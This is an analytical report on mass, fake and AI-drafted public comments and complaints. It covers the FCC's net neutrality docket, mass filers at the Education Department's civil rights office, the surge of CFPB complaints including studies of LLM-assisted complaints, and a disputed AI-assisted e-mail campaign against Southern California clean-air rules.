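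None of these faults concerned who had written the comments, but they cast some doubt on the FCC's assurance that the mass of form letters had in no way impeded its ability to identify the important issues. The agency may, however, have overlooked or underrated these three issues for reasons unrelated to the flood.

The fakes mattered more in a case about access to FCC records. The New York Times had requested logs from the FCC's automated filing interface, which recorded the internet address each submission came from and the kind of software that sent it. The FCC objected that releasing them would invade commenters' privacy and require too much work. In April 2020 a federal judge in New York, Lorna Schofield, ordered their release. According to the Department of Justice's summary, *N.Y. Times Co. v. FCC* (2020), she reasoned that the data could show whether fraud had interfered with the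 rulemaking, and that the FCC had warned commenters that their submissions would be public. If forgeries drown out genuine comments, she wrote, "then the notice-and-comment process has failed". The FCC appealed but later dropped the appeal, according to MediaPost's *FCC Drops Appeal, Will Provide Data About Net Neutrality Commenters*.

### Do mass comments change rules?

Party control seems to have mattered more than the comments in the two net neutrality rulemakings. The first, in 2014, drew nearly 4 million comments. American Commitment, a conservative group that had gathered about 800,000 of them, declared a "landslide" against regulation. The FCC, with a Democratic majority, adopted strong rules anyway by a vote of 3–2. In 2017 Kao estimated that 99.7% of the comments that did not look duplicated or prewritten favoured keeping those rules, but the Republican majority repealed them, also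 by 3–2.

Two decisions by one agency on a partisan question are limited evidence. Research on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) covers more rules and less famous ones. Balla and colleagues give figures on who organised the letters about the federally protected waters rule.

Prasad's comparison of campaigns' requests with the EPA's final rules bears more directly on influence. The two matched completely in only 19% of cases.

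Even the 19% probably overstates the effect of volume. The agency may already have intended to do what a campaign asked. Officials may also have acted on a detailed technical comment in which the campaign's sponsor made the same request. A better test would compare requests with equally good technical support but very different numbers of letters. Still, the low rate of complete matches makes it unlikely that an organiser can usually get its way at the EPA by volume alone.

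The comments in the industry's 2017 campaign were meant to make Pai's decision look popular. He had already proposed the repeal, so the campaign did not depend on persuading FCC staff. The lead generators also sent half a million fake letters to Congress. A study that compares comments with the text of final rules would miss this kind of influence, which resembles how politicians used indecency complaints a decade earlier.

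### Should agencies count comments?

Herz thinks people who were outraged by the fake comments wrongly treated comments as votes. A false vote corrupts an election because the right result is whatever most voters chose. Whether a rule is right depends on the law, the facts and the agency's reasoning, so a comment is worth only as much as its content, regardless of who sent it or how many others sent the same one. He argues that a useful comment, unlike a vote, cannot be faked. Borrowing an analogy from the legal scholar Cynthia Farina, he compares falsely attributed comments to pink eye because they look terrible but do little damage.

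Herz's claim about useful comments needs qualifying, as he partly acknowledges, because a comment with invented data looks useful until someone checks it. Checking takes staff time, and LLMs have made plausible technical detail easy to produce. His argument also deals better with the harm to the agency's decision than with the harm to people such as the relatives of dead "commenters", who are harmed whether or not anyone counted the comments.

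*Should Mass Comments Count?*, by the law professor Nina Mendelson, argues that public sentiment should carry some weight, as a reason for officials to look again at a proposal. An essay from the Center for Progressive Reform notes that the Administrative Procedure Act invites "written data, views, or arguments", and a person can hold a view without having any data. Many rules also involve choices about values that technical evidence cannot settle. How far an internet provider may favour some websites over others is at least partly such a choice.

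Both positions reject a simple count, but they disagree about whether the preferences expressed in comments tell an agency anything worth knowing. Herz has the stronger argument, because comments are a very poor sample of the public even when every sender is genuine. Williams reports that 75% of Republicans and 89% of Democrats opposed the repeal. Among the apparently original comments, opposition was 99.7%. Those comments correctly showed that most people opposed the repeal but badly understated the size of the minority, and the full docket, including the fakes, was no guide to public opinion at all. An agency that wants to know what the public prefers would do better to commission a survey. Comments can still alert it to an objection or a group of people it had overlooked, but only if it reads them.

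### The 2021 recommendation

ACUS adopted its recommendation on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments in June 2021, six weeks after James published her findings. Balla, who had helped write the study behind the recommendation, told Nextgov/FCW for *Spamming democracy* (2023) that people really worry about the combination of all three in one docket, which is what the FCC had received.

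For mass comments, ACUS advises agencies to use software that groups duplicates and to encourage organisers to file one comment with many signatures. Agencies could also change how they display comments online, for instance by posting a single copy of an identical letter, according to Next TV's *FCC Gets Federal Direction on Handling Bogus, Mass Comments*. People whose names appear on comments they did not send should be able to report them and ask the agency to remove them from the online docket or make them anonymous. That would have met the main request of the people impersonated in 2017. The recommendation also encourages agencies to tell the public more plainly which kinds of comments are most helpful, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021).

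Grouping duplicates would have reduced the student's 7.7 million comments to one item. It would have worked less well on comments written from Media Bridge's template, and it does not show whether a named person agreed to comment.

The recommendation is not binding, and some agencies were already doing part of what it recommends. According to a draft from April 2021, agencies were using de-duplication software, and Regulations.gov offered tools to check that a commenter was human. The FCC runs its own filing system, so those tools do not automatically protect it. In November 2024, the White House office that reviews major regulations began taking its own steps to deal with all three kinds of comment (Edwards, 2024, *OIRA Takes Steps to Modernize Regulatory Comment Process*).

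These measures concern comments, which an agency may answer as a group. They offer little help to an office that must evaluate thousands of separate complaints from one person who uses her real name and is often right.

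## Mass filers at the US education civil rights office, 2016–2018

The Office for Civil Rights (OCR) at the US Department of Education enforces the laws against discrimination in schools, universities and libraries. Three people filed 41% of the 16,720 complaints it received in fiscal 2016, the year ending September 2016, and 23% of the 12,837 it received the next year, according to Green's *DeVos Education Dept. Begins Dismissing Civil Rights Cases in Name of Efficiency* (2018). In March 2018 OCR told its staff to dismiss complaints from mass filers like these, whether or not the complaints were valid. Staff dismissed 711 before OCR withdrew the rule that November, during a lawsuit over it.

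Anyone can complain to the U.S. Department of Education's Office for Civil Rights (OCR), including on behalf of somebody else, and most of its work comes from complaints. In fiscal 2016 it began only 13 compliance reviews, which are investigations it opens on its own initiative. It had the equivalent of 563 full-time staff, 11% fewer than ten years earlier, while complaints had nearly tripled, according to OCR's *Securing Equal Educational Opportunity* (2016).

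### Athletics and websites

One person, whom OCR does not name, filed 6,157 of the complaints in fiscal 2016, alleging sex discrimination in school athletics. That leaves roughly 700 for the other two mass filers combined. The law firm Franczek notes in *OCR Complaints* that the total rose 61% from the year before, but would have risen by 171 complaints without the athletics filings.

The best-known mass filer was Marcie Lipsitt, a disability rights advocate in Michigan. She estimated in March 2018 that she had filed more than 2,400 complaints in two years about websites that did not work for people who were blind or could not use a mouse. *New Guidelines Let Civil Rights Office Ignore Cases From Serial Complainers* (Samuels, 2018) lists school systems, universities, libraries and state education departments among her targets. OCR recorded only 55 complaints about web access in fiscal 2016,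 so she probably filed most of hers later.

OCR's counting method also raised the totals. Under the U.S. Department of Education Office for Civil Rights' *Case Processing Manual* (2018), staff open a separate case for each school that a complaint names, so one letter about 50 colleges becomes 50 cases. Unlike the many copies of the same objection to one broadcast that the FCC had counted, these cases concerned different institutions, and each could involve a separate violation that needed its own remedy.

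### The March 2018 rule

From March 5, 2018, the manual required staff to dismiss a complaint if it was "a continuation of a pattern of complaints previously filed with OCR" by the same person or group against multiple institutions. Staff also had to dismiss first-time complaints against multiple institutions that together placed "an unreasonable burden on OCR's resources". OCR could then consider a compliance review or technical assistance (advising schools on how to comply), but it did not have to do either.

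The part of the rule about patterns did not require complaints to be without merit, or even to burden OCR. The National Federation of the Blind's *Second Amended Complaint for Injunctive and Declaratory Relief* (2019), from the lawsuit over the rule, argues that two complaints about unrelated problems at different schools could count as a pattern. The previous manual, from 2015, allowed but did not require staff to close a complaint as part of a pattern, and only if OCR had found the earlier complaints to be without merit.

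Another provision extended the rule to people who had never complained before. Once OCR had dismissed a complaint as part of a pattern, staff had to dismiss any later complaint against the same school that made a similar allegation based on the same facts. OCR could therefore dismiss a blind student's complaint about her college's website because it had already dismissed Lipsitt's. The advocates allege that OCR turned new complainants away on these grounds.

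The same revision ended complainants' right to appeal when OCR closed a case for lack of evidence. A senior official told Samuels that appeals rarely changed the outcome and took up staff time that could go to resolving cases. A lawyer whose firm represents about 80 school districts in Virginia thought the change was fair, because schools had never had the right to appeal.

### What OCR dismissed

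A 2021 audit by the U.S. Department of Education's Office of Inspector General, *The Office for Civil Rights’ Complaint Dismissal Process*, found that one person had filed 669 of the 711 dismissed complaints (94%). That person was almost certainly Lipsitt, who counted 671 dismissals, according to EDUCAUSE's *The Department of Education’s Office of Civil Rights Reverses Course*. About 84% of the dismissed allegations concerned websites. Only one concerned athletics, the subject of the largest flood, perhaps because OCR had already closed the athletics complaints.

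The rule saved less work than the talk of thousands of cases suggests. The 711 complaints equaled less than 6% of the number OCR received in fiscal 2017, and staff had already put a lot of time into some of them. In 44 cases, staff had evaluated a school's website, saved screenshots and begun negotiating with the school, which wanted to settle. In three more, investigators had found a violation and were negotiating a remedy. Headquarters told the regional offices to drop these negotiations too. An official told the auditors that this would spare staff the time-consuming work of monitoring whether the schools kept their promises.

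Staff also applied the rule inconsistently. OCR never formally defined a "pattern", and the auditors found that staff had dismissed two complaints that each named only one institution and came from people with no history of filing.

### The lawsuit and the reversal

On May 31, 2018, the National Federation of the Blind, the NAACP and the Council of Parent Attorneys and Advocates, a group for the families of disabled children, sued the department. They relied on a department regulation that says officials "will make a prompt investigation" whenever a complaint or other information indicates a possible violation. *Heckler v. Chaney* gives agencies wide freedom not to enforce, but the groups could argue that this regulation had taken that freedom away from OCR. They also argued that the department should have invited public comment before changing the manual.

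OCR began to move away from the rule before changing it in writing. One regional director told the auditors that staff had received an oral instruction in May to stop using the rule because of the lawsuit. Most other regional offices remembered hearing this only in October or November.

Kenneth Marcus became head of OCR in June. On November 19, OCR issued a new *Case Processing Manual* (2018) that omitted the pattern rule and included a right of appeal. OCR also promised to reopen the dismissed complaints as directed investigations, which it starts itself. It later told the auditors that Marcus had wanted to make improvements. Catherine Lhamon, who had led the office under President Obama, called the reversal "a litigation-protective move" in an interview for *DeVos Team Tempering Its Changes to Process of Civil Rights Complaints* (Samuels and Klein, 2018).

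The groups continued their lawsuit. The new manual still told staff to dismiss any complaint that repeated one OCR had already dismissed. A directed investigation could also consist of little more than technical assistance. The groups said Lipsitt heard less from investigators than before.

In the *Settlement Agreement* (2020), OCR agreed to handle the reopened cases under its ordinary complaint procedure. It also agreed to reissue its findings in 24 website cases that it had closed for insufficient evidence, and to offer an appeal to people who had lost that right in 2018. The department paid $50,000 towards the groups' legal costs and admitted no liability. The settlement ended the case without a final ruling on whether OCR could refuse complaints because there were too many. The EU's highest court later considered a similar question in the case of a person with 77 complaints.

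### How many cases OCR reopened

The National Federation of the Blind (2020) announced after the settlement that OCR had reopened all of the nearly 700 disability complaints. The auditors could not confirm this because OCR had given the new investigations new case numbers without recording which dismissed complaint each one replaced. When the auditors matched cases by school name and state, they found a possible counterpart for 694 of the 711 complaints. When they also matched by type of allegation, the number fell to 677, and they found that some of the matches were wrong when they read the files.

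OCR then produced its own list, which showed that it had reopened all but six complaints and dealt with those six in other ways. The auditors examined 14 doubtful-looking pairs on the list and found that the allegations did not match in 11. In February 2021 OCR said it had reviewed every case and reopened or otherwise resolved them all. It probably did reopen nearly all of them, since even with cruder methods the auditors found a possible match for at least 95%.

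The outcomes of the reopened cases are less clear. In October 2019 the advocacy groups said all but two of the investigations into Lipsitt's complaints were still open. OCR closed 24 website cases for insufficient evidence, which suggests some complaints were unfounded, although some schools may have repaired their websites during the delay.

### What the complaints achieved

Green reports that Lipsitt's complaints had led to more than 1,000 agreements in which institutions promised to make their websites accessible. That is roughly four in ten of the complaints she had filed by then. Hundreds of the others were still open when OCR dismissed them. In all of fiscal 2016, by comparison, OCR resolved 1,116 cases of all kinds by securing changes at a school. Seth Galanter, another former OCR official, said the office had found that Lipsitt's complaints had merit. He thought that excluding people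 who reported actual violations amounted to "ignoring the evidence that's right in front of your face".

However, schools have less reason to keep their agreements if nobody checks. In *Ed. Dept. Sued Over New Approach to Civil Rights Complaints* (Samuels, 2018), Lipsitt says that OCR was sending weaker agreements to institutions that had already settled. The new versions dropped requirements to meet certain technical standards, train staff every year and report on progress by set dates. The number of websites that became usable may therefore be well below 1,000.

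### Who decides what the office works on

Debora Osgood, who worked at OCR for 25 years and now represents schools, made the best case for the rule. She told Green that one person could clog all 12 regional offices and in effect decide how the agency used many of its resources. The auditors confirm that many regional offices had warned they were becoming overwhelmed. A valid complaint about a college website may be less urgent than one about a child whom teachers keep physically restraining. According to Galanter, most complainants are parents who have never filed a similar complaint, and they would have had to wait longer.

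Lhamon objected that a limit on filings would in effect cap the number of children who might be harmed. But she admitted that her office had struggled to respond on time. She had looked for a way to manage large numbers of complaints from one person without compromising an investigation, and found none.

Osgood's argument is a good reason to handle Lipsitt's complaints after more urgent ones, but not to dismiss them, especially when a school was already negotiating. OCR had investigated many of her earlier allegations, so it knew unusually well how often they held up. Her record should have made a new complaint more credible, but under the rule it was grounds for dismissal.

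OCR was short of staff, but within weeks of the rule taking effect, Congress gave it $117 million, $8.5 million more than the year before and $10 million more than the administration had requested. Congress said the money was for hiring staff so that the office could investigate complaints effectively.

### Alternatives to dismissal

In June 2019 OCR created a national team for the reopened website cases, with two managers, contractors who specialised in web accessibility and one staff member from each regional office. The inspector general criticised OCR for not taking a similar step when the complaints first began to accumulate. OCR said the team got much better results than its earlier approach, but the audit includes no figures for them.

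A specialist team was probably the better way to handle the complaints. Its members can use the same tests and draft agreement for hundreds of schools and still reach a separate finding on each. Merging the complaints into a single case would save more time, but one college's broken website is not evidence that another's is broken.

Technical assistance takes even fewer resources, and OCR did provide some. It held webinars for schools and said that only 115 of the dismissed complaints concerned institutions that had not taken part. But a school could attend a webinar without fixing its website. OCR could have offered help first and kept each case open until someone had checked the website. The March 2018 manual already allowed part of this. Under its "rapid resolution" process, staff could close a complaint without an agreement or monitoring once they had verified that the school had fixed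 the problem.

Mass filing continued after Lipsitt. According to the U.S. Department of Education's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Request*, a single complainant filed 7,399 complaints in fiscal 2022, or 39% of the total, and one filed 5,590 in 2023, or 29%. The department excludes these complaints from its investigators' average caseload, which it put at 42 cases in 2023. Including them would raise the average to about 59. Excluding them makes sense only if they take much less work than other complaints. If the athletics complaints of 2016 also took much less work, the 41% share overstated how much of OCR's time the mass filers used.

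## The US consumer finance complaint database, 2019–2026

Complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) nearly doubled in 2024 and more than doubled in 2025. The agency received 352,400 in 2019, 994,000 in 2021, 1.66 million in 2023, 3.19 million in 2024 and 6.64 million in 2025. Credit reporting accounted for 88% of the 2025 total. In its annual report, the CFPB blames the increase on credit repair firms, social media influencers who give financial advice, and AI tools that help people file spurious complaints in bulk, but its own figures support only part of that explanation.

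### How the CFPB uses complaints

The CFPB could handle this growth because it passes most complaints on automatically. In 2025 companies met the 15- or 60-day deadline for answering 99.6% of the complaints it forwarded. An answer must address every issue the consumer raised and include the relevant documents. CFPB staff review the answers and have found that companies sometimes mention documents without attaching them.

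Most complaints also appear in a public database, which shows the company, the product, the type of problem, how the company closed the case and whether it answered late. The CFPB leaves out duplicates and any complaint that a company returns because it suspects fraud or an unauthorised third party. For over a decade, consumers could also choose to publish their own account of what happened, according to Jacobs (2026), in *The Federal Agency That’s Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly*. Publicity gives companies another reason to respond well. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief*, cite research showing that published complaints discipline banks because depositors react to them.

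When officials use complaints to set priorities, they both count the submissions and read consumers' narratives and attached documents. The counts need careful interpretation because enforcement can cause complaints as well as result from them. Complaints about checking and savings accounts jumped in early 2025 after the CFPB announced several enforcement cases.

### Why credit repair firms use templates

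A credit report lists a person's debts and payment record, and lenders, landlords and some employers use it to judge applicants. Three nationwide credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, compile these reports from information that lenders and debt collectors supply. A missed payment on a report can make borrowing more expensive for years, so people will pay to have it removed.

Credit repair firms exploit the dispute rules in the Fair Credit Reporting Act. A bureau must investigate an entry that a consumer disputes and delete it if it is wrong or if nobody can verify it in time. The bureau must also block entries that result from identity theft. These rules protect people from errors they could never disprove themselves, but a dispute can also remove an accurate entry if the lender does not confirm it. In *CFPB Changes Consumer Complaint System* (2026), the lenders' trade group AFSA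 describes the aim of the misuse as removing "accurate but derogatory information".

A firm can dispute an entry directly with the credit bureau, then try again for free by complaining through the CFPB. The federal agency forwards the complaint with a deadline for responding, and the credit bureaus generally treat it as a dispute or as a request to block information. The firm can use a template because the letter only has to challenge the entry, and the credit bureau and the lender then have to find the evidence. Each additional customer therefore costs the firm almost nothing.

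Some of the arguments in the 2025 complaints look copied. Many people who complained about debt collectors demanded the original "wet ink" contract, a request few would think of on their own. Others told the credit bureaus that compiling their personal information violated their privacy, although the law allows it. Paid firms may have supplied this wording, but it could equally have come from a free video, since influencers encourage their followers to file their own complaints.

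The complaint form also lets one person file several complaints in a single session. Someone who finds one wrong entry can complain about the lender and all three large credit bureaus, which produces four complaints. About 5.1 million of the 5.8 million credit reporting complaints in 2025 were about those three bureaus. If everyone had complained about all three at once, those 5.1 million complaints would have come from 1.7 million sessions. The CFPB says that people now file more complaints per session and return more often. Unlike the FCC's duplicates, each of these complaints requires separate work, because each bureau keeps its own file and has to correct it.

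The complaints came disproportionately from the South. Georgia had the highest rate of any state, at about 4,300 credit reporting complaints per 100,000 residents, roughly 29 times the rate in Vermont, which had the lowest. For all other products combined, Georgia's rate was about eight times Vermont's. Credit repair firms may advertise more heavily in the South, but more people there may also have damaged credit and so more to gain from a correction.

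### Testing the CFPB's explanation

The annual report describes AI's role in two ways. Its chapter on credit reporting attributes the growth in complaints to credit repair firms, influencers and changes in how consumers file, and says that LLMs and AI agents "only further complicate this area". Its closing chapter says the growth coincided with technologies that "empower bad actors to flood the system". It adds that spurious complaints make it harder to address real grievances, and harder for the agency to monitor risk and decide where to act first. The closing chapter makes the much stronger claim, but neither chapter estimates how many complaints came from LLMs or agents.

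Complaints nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so AI cannot have started the growth. But the steepest increases came in 2024 and 2025, so AI may have accelerated it.

The best official evidence of abuse is the number of complaints that companies returned. In 2025 they returned about 469,800 because they suspected the consumer of fraud, either in the complaint or with a financial product, and 63,200 because they thought a third party had filed without permission. These were 9% of the complaints the CFPB forwarded. They would explain at most about 15% of the increase from 2024 to 2025, assuming every suspicion was correct and companies had returned nothing the year before. Companies also returned 302,200 complaints as duplicates, which the CFPB excludes from its totals.

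But one credit bureau made more than 90% of the returns for suspected fraud. It therefore returned at least 420,000 complaints for that reason, and the other 4,000 or so companies together returned fewer than 50,000. If the three large bureaus received similar numbers of complaints, this one suspected fraud in about a quarter of its complaints, and the other two in at most 1 or 2% of theirs.

Consumers often complain about all three bureaus at once, so real fraud rates are unlikely to differ that much. One bureau may be too quick to suspect fraud, or the other two may miss most of it. The CFPB acknowledged in June 2026 that companies had been using the options for returning complaints differently. The total of 469,800 therefore mostly reflects one company's practice. It would also leave out misleading templates that a credit repair firm sent with the customer's permission.

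The outcomes of complaints complicate the CFPB's account further. Companies closed 40% of credit reporting complaints in 2025 with non-monetary relief, typically by correcting or deleting an entry. Complaints about other products less often led to a correction, but they produced nearly all the money:

| Product | Complaints in 2025 | Closed with money | Closed with other relief | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
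| Credit reporting | 5,806,800 | under 1% | 40% | $2.1 million |
| Debt collection | 387,400 | under 1% | 23% | $1.1 million |
| Credit cards | 114,100 | 12% | 19% | $20.7 million |
| Checking and savings | 104,200 | 10% | 5% | $59.7 million |
| Money transfers and virtual currency | 102,900 | 2% | 2% | $16.4 million |

A 40% success rate would be surprising if most credit reporting complaints were spurious. The CFPB said in its June statement that the three bureaus reported more updates and deletions to "inaccurate" entries than in earlier years. The bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2025, up about 60% from 1.3 million in 2024. Complaints of all kinds more than doubled, so the success rate probably fell, which fits the CFPB's claim that the additional complaints were weaker on average.

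Relief does not prove that a complaint was valid, because a credit bureau may delete an accurate entry that nobody verified. Companies also differed in what they counted as non-monetary relief. When CFPB staff found a complaint in the wrong category, the company had most often reported only an explanation even though the consumer had received relief.

How a complaint is resolved also depends on company policy. Wang and colleagues examined 176,942 complaints about checking and savings accounts from 2018 to 2026, of which 14.9% ended in monetary relief. The company involved predicted the response better than anything else they tested, including the type of problem. At JPMorgan Chase, the share ending in monetary relief fell from roughly 35–45% in the early years to below 15%, while at Bank of America it mostly stayed between 30% and 50%. Differences in the validity of complaints are unlikely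 to explain a gap this large.

There is little sign that the flood made the CFPB slower to forward real complaints. On March 2, 2026, only 0.03% of the previous year's complaints, or about 2,000, were still pending with the agency. Most of the extra work fell on companies, especially the three credit bureaus. The published figures do not show whether companies investigated less carefully as a result.

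It is harder to judge how much spurious complaints damaged the CFPB's ability to set priorities, because the bureau names no company that it investigated or overlooked as a result. Officials can set credit reporting aside and study the other 830,000 or so complaints, more than twice the number they received on all subjects in 2019. That would only partly solve the problem, because credit disputes have spread into other categories. The CFPB calls credit reporting a principal reason for the growth in debt collection complaints, and the most common issue in credit card complaints was a problem with a credit report or score. Officials would therefore have to filter by both product and issue, which the database records.

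### How much of the text comes from LLMs

The American study behind Rosenbaum's 18% figure covered 687,241 complaints to the CFPB. It compared word frequencies in text people wrote before ChatGPT with those in text LLMs produced, then calculated which mixture of the two best matched the complaints from each period. By late 2024, about 18% of the text appeared to be LLM-assisted, and the share was higher in areas with less educated populations. The method estimates the share across a large body of text and cannot identify which complaints used an LLM.

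In *The adoption and efficacy of large language models in US consumer financial*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2026) used a commercial AI detector to classify 1,134,512 complaints individually, covering March 2015 to March 2024. They counted a complaint as AI-written only if the detector gave it a score of at least 99%. The AI-written share was close to zero before ChatGPT's release and reached 9.8% by March 2024. A second detector agreed with the first on 94.1% of the complaints they checked.

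The two estimates are compatible because the lower one stops several months earlier and uses a strict threshold, which probably misses complaints that people drafted themselves and then polished with an LLM. In the detector study, LLM use at first grew fastest in areas where more residents spoke a language other than English at home, but it had become more even across areas by 2024.

These estimates suggest that LLM drafting was not the main cause of the growth in 2024. If 18% of that year's complaints were LLM-assisted, there were about 570,000 of them. Total complaints rose by 1.53 million, so LLM-assisted complaints would explain less than two-fifths of the increase even if none of those people would have complained without an LLM, and many probably would have. The estimate assumes that complaints with published narratives are typical of the rest, and it doesn't cover 2025, when complaints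 rose most. Neither method would count an old template that software sent in bulk, because a person may have written it.

### Do LLM-assisted complaints win more often?

Shin and colleagues also compared outcomes for 244,407 complaints filed after ChatGPT's release. Companies granted some form of relief in 49.3% of the complaints that the detector classified as AI-written and 39.9% of those it classified as human-written. Second-hand accounts of this research give other numbers, probably because it went through several versions. *Large language models can enhance persuasion through linguistic feature alignment* (Shin and Kim, 2023), an early version, covered about 820,000 complaints, roughly 300,000 fewer than the final paper.

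People who use an LLM may have different problems or complain about different companies, so the gap of 9.4 percentage points does not prove that LLM use raises the chance of relief. To estimate its effect, the researchers used two instrumental variables, which are factors that influence LLM use but have no other effect on relief: the share of households in a zip code with internet access, and the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home. Both measures predate ChatGPT and predicted LLM use. Assuming that companies do not otherwise treat complaints from these areas differently, the researchers estimated that using an LLM raises the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.9 to 8.9.

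They tested the assumption on 624,588 complaints from before ChatGPT. If companies had favoured these areas for some other reason, the two measures should have predicted relief then too, but they did not. The test cannot rule out other changes after 2022. For example, credit repair firms may have expanded most in the same places, and the database does not show whether an LLM-drafted complaint came from a customer or a firm. The main regressions also do not control directly for which company received the complaint, although Wang and colleagues found that this matters greatly.

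Three experiments avoid these problems. The researchers took real complaints, had ChatGPT improve the writing without changing the facts, and asked 1,010 people in total to imagine handling complaints for a company. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely they were to offer money. Edited complaints scored about 0.3 points higher in the first two experiments. In the third, where the edited versions were no longer than the originals, the difference was 0.17. Length may therefore explain some of the earlier effect, although the third experiment also used different complaints.

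So better writing probably helps, but the size of the effect in practice is less certain. The participants risked no money and did not know which complaints an LLM had edited. A credit bureau that receives thousands of polished letters may learn to discount them. Most relief in the real data was also non-monetary.

Shin and colleagues found that people who used LLMs would otherwise have been less likely than similar consumers to win relief. A company that dismissed complaints because they sounded AI-written would therefore hurt people who already tend to do badly. The researchers suggest building LLM assistance into the CFPB's complaint form and checking whether companies give the same answer to well-written and badly written complaints with similar facts.

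### Leadership and staff

The Trump administration has its own reasons to criticize the complaint system. In April 2025 the CFPB's new leaders tried to dismiss nearly 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees, but a federal judge blocked the layoffs. They also dropped many of the enforcement cases they had inherited. An agency with fewer investigators would struggle to follow up on complaints even if every one were genuine. In a July 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Kim (2026) accused the leadership of eroding the complaint program and noted that the CFPB had previously taken enforcement action against the big credit reporting companies over their data practices.

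More than half of the increase since 2019 came in 2025, the year the leadership changed. But complaints had already nearly doubled in 2024, so the change cannot explain all of the growth. The credit repair explanation also predates the new leaders, since the CFPB discussed the growing role of third parties in January 2022, under President Biden's appointee. Weaker enforcement might have encouraged companies to treat customers worse in 2025, which would produce more complaints, but complaint totals alone are not enough to separate that effect from the spread of templates.

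Politics has probably had more influence on the remedy. National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes* reports that the credit bureaus' trade group wanted a prominent notice at the start of the complaint process, two-factor authentication and a limit on complaints per phone number. The CFPB has since adopted the first two. These measures may still be reasonable, since the bureaus receive most of the complaints and may well see abuse first, but the bureaus also benefit if fewer people complain.

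### The 2026 changes

On February 4, 2026, the CFPB added pages of warnings to its complaint portal telling consumers to dispute an entry with the credit bureau before complaining. Cooley's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal* describes these as two disclosures and an attestation, which appear to apply only to complaints about inaccurate or incomplete reports. Experts cited in National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt* warned that the added "friction" would deter legitimate complaints. The warnings' bold, legalistic language may be a particular obstacle for people who read English poorly.

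In 88% of credit reporting complaints in 2025, consumers said they had already tried to resolve the problem with the company. If that is true, the dispute-first rule should affect few of them. But the companies' records show a different rate, and the CFPB is working with the bureaus on ways to identify earlier disputes. It may also let bureaus return a complaint if they find the consumer has not disputed the entry. That would give the bureaus another way to close complaints about themselves, and the three have already used the existing options very unevenly.

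The CFPB made a second set of changes in June, blaming credit repair firms and social media influencers for abuse of the portal (Berry, 2026, *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*). People who create an online account must now verify an e-mail address and a mobile phone number, and the agency plans to check postal addresses when people file. These checks should make it harder to file under invented names, but credit repair firms have real customers who can pass on their verification codes. The CFPB also added text to the form stressing that third parties must disclose their involvement. That requirement targets credit repair firms more directly, but it depends on their honesty. The agency is also preparing guidance for people with good reason to file for someone else, such as the adult children of ageing parents.

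The agency also gave companies a new manual that defines each way to close a complaint more clearly, and it is considering a category for users who appear to abuse the process. It redefined its backlog to include only complaints that have waited more than 30 days for action, and it now treats newer ones as routine work in progress. This may help staff find neglected cases, but it also reduces the reported backlog without staff processing any complaints.

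The June announcement includes no figures on whether complaints had fallen since February. Even a sharp fall would be ambiguous, because warnings can discourage honest consumers as well as template firms. If the changes mainly stopped spurious filings, the share of complaints that companies return should fall and the share that ends in relief should rise. But the new manual changes how companies report both, so comparisons with 2025 will be unreliable. CFPB staff could still judge a random sample of complaints from before and after the changes by the same standard.

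On August 14 the CFPB announced that it would stop publishing consumers' narratives. Jacobs reports that the agency called them "a less-than-representative sample of one-sided experiences", and Berry (2026), in *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*, also gives one-sidedness as its reason. The description is accurate, but it was just as accurate before the flood, and readers of a complaint database presumably know that they are seeing one side. The agency also ended its public data visualisations, and consumer advocates warned that patterns of misconduct would become harder to see, according to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*. Both estimates of LLM use relied on the published narratives, so independent researchers cannot repeat them for new complaints unless the CFPB gives them access.

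## Disputed comments on a Southern California clean-air rule, 2025

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against rules meant to steer buyers from gas heaters to electric ones. The district had received more than 20,000 e-mails opposing the rules through CiviClick, a company that sells AI tools for advocacy campaigns. When staff checked a small sample, three people said they knew nothing about the e-mails sent in their names. CiviClick denies sending anything without consent and says it did not use AI in this campaign.

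### The rules and the campaign

The rules covered furnaces and water heaters, which emit nitrogen oxides, a main ingredient of smog. Manufacturers would have had sales targets for electric heat pumps, starting at 30% in 2027 and rising to 90% by 2036. They would also have paid $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold, as Takemura explains in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths.

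Customers could still have bought gas heaters. An earlier draft would have required zero-emission replacements in residential buildings from 2029, but the district weakened it after the regional gas utility SoCalGas and other businesses opposed it, according to Newsday.

Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, ran the e-mail campaign and hired CiviClick. He and CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, described their work in a sponsored Campaigns and Elections interview, *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. Klink says he needed "real emails from real voters very quickly". Clevinger says his company approached more than half a million people from its database of advocates. If each e-mail came from a different person, about 4% of the people approached sent one.

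The number of people was probably smaller than the number of e-mails. The district amended the rules partway through the campaign, and its staff pointed out that the earlier e-mails concerned the old version. Klink and CiviClick then ran a second round, which produced three times as many e-mails as the first. Some people may have written in both rounds.

Klink has not said who paid, and he did not answer when the Los Angeles Times asked him while reporting its February 2026 investigation. That investigation, which Government Technology reprinted as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, brought the dispute to wide attention. Klink runs his own firm but is also a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of SoCalGas. That connection is a good reason to ask whether Sempra paid, but it is not evidence that it did.

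### What an AI advocacy platform does

Advocacy platforms let people send officials a message about a cause without writing it from scratch. Many campaigns give everyone the same letter, but CiviClick says its software can ask people questions, such as how a tax increase would affect their budgets, and use AI to write e-mails based on their answers. CiviClick also uses AI to predict who is likely to respond to a campaign, according to *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a Fast Company article reposted by QOSHE.

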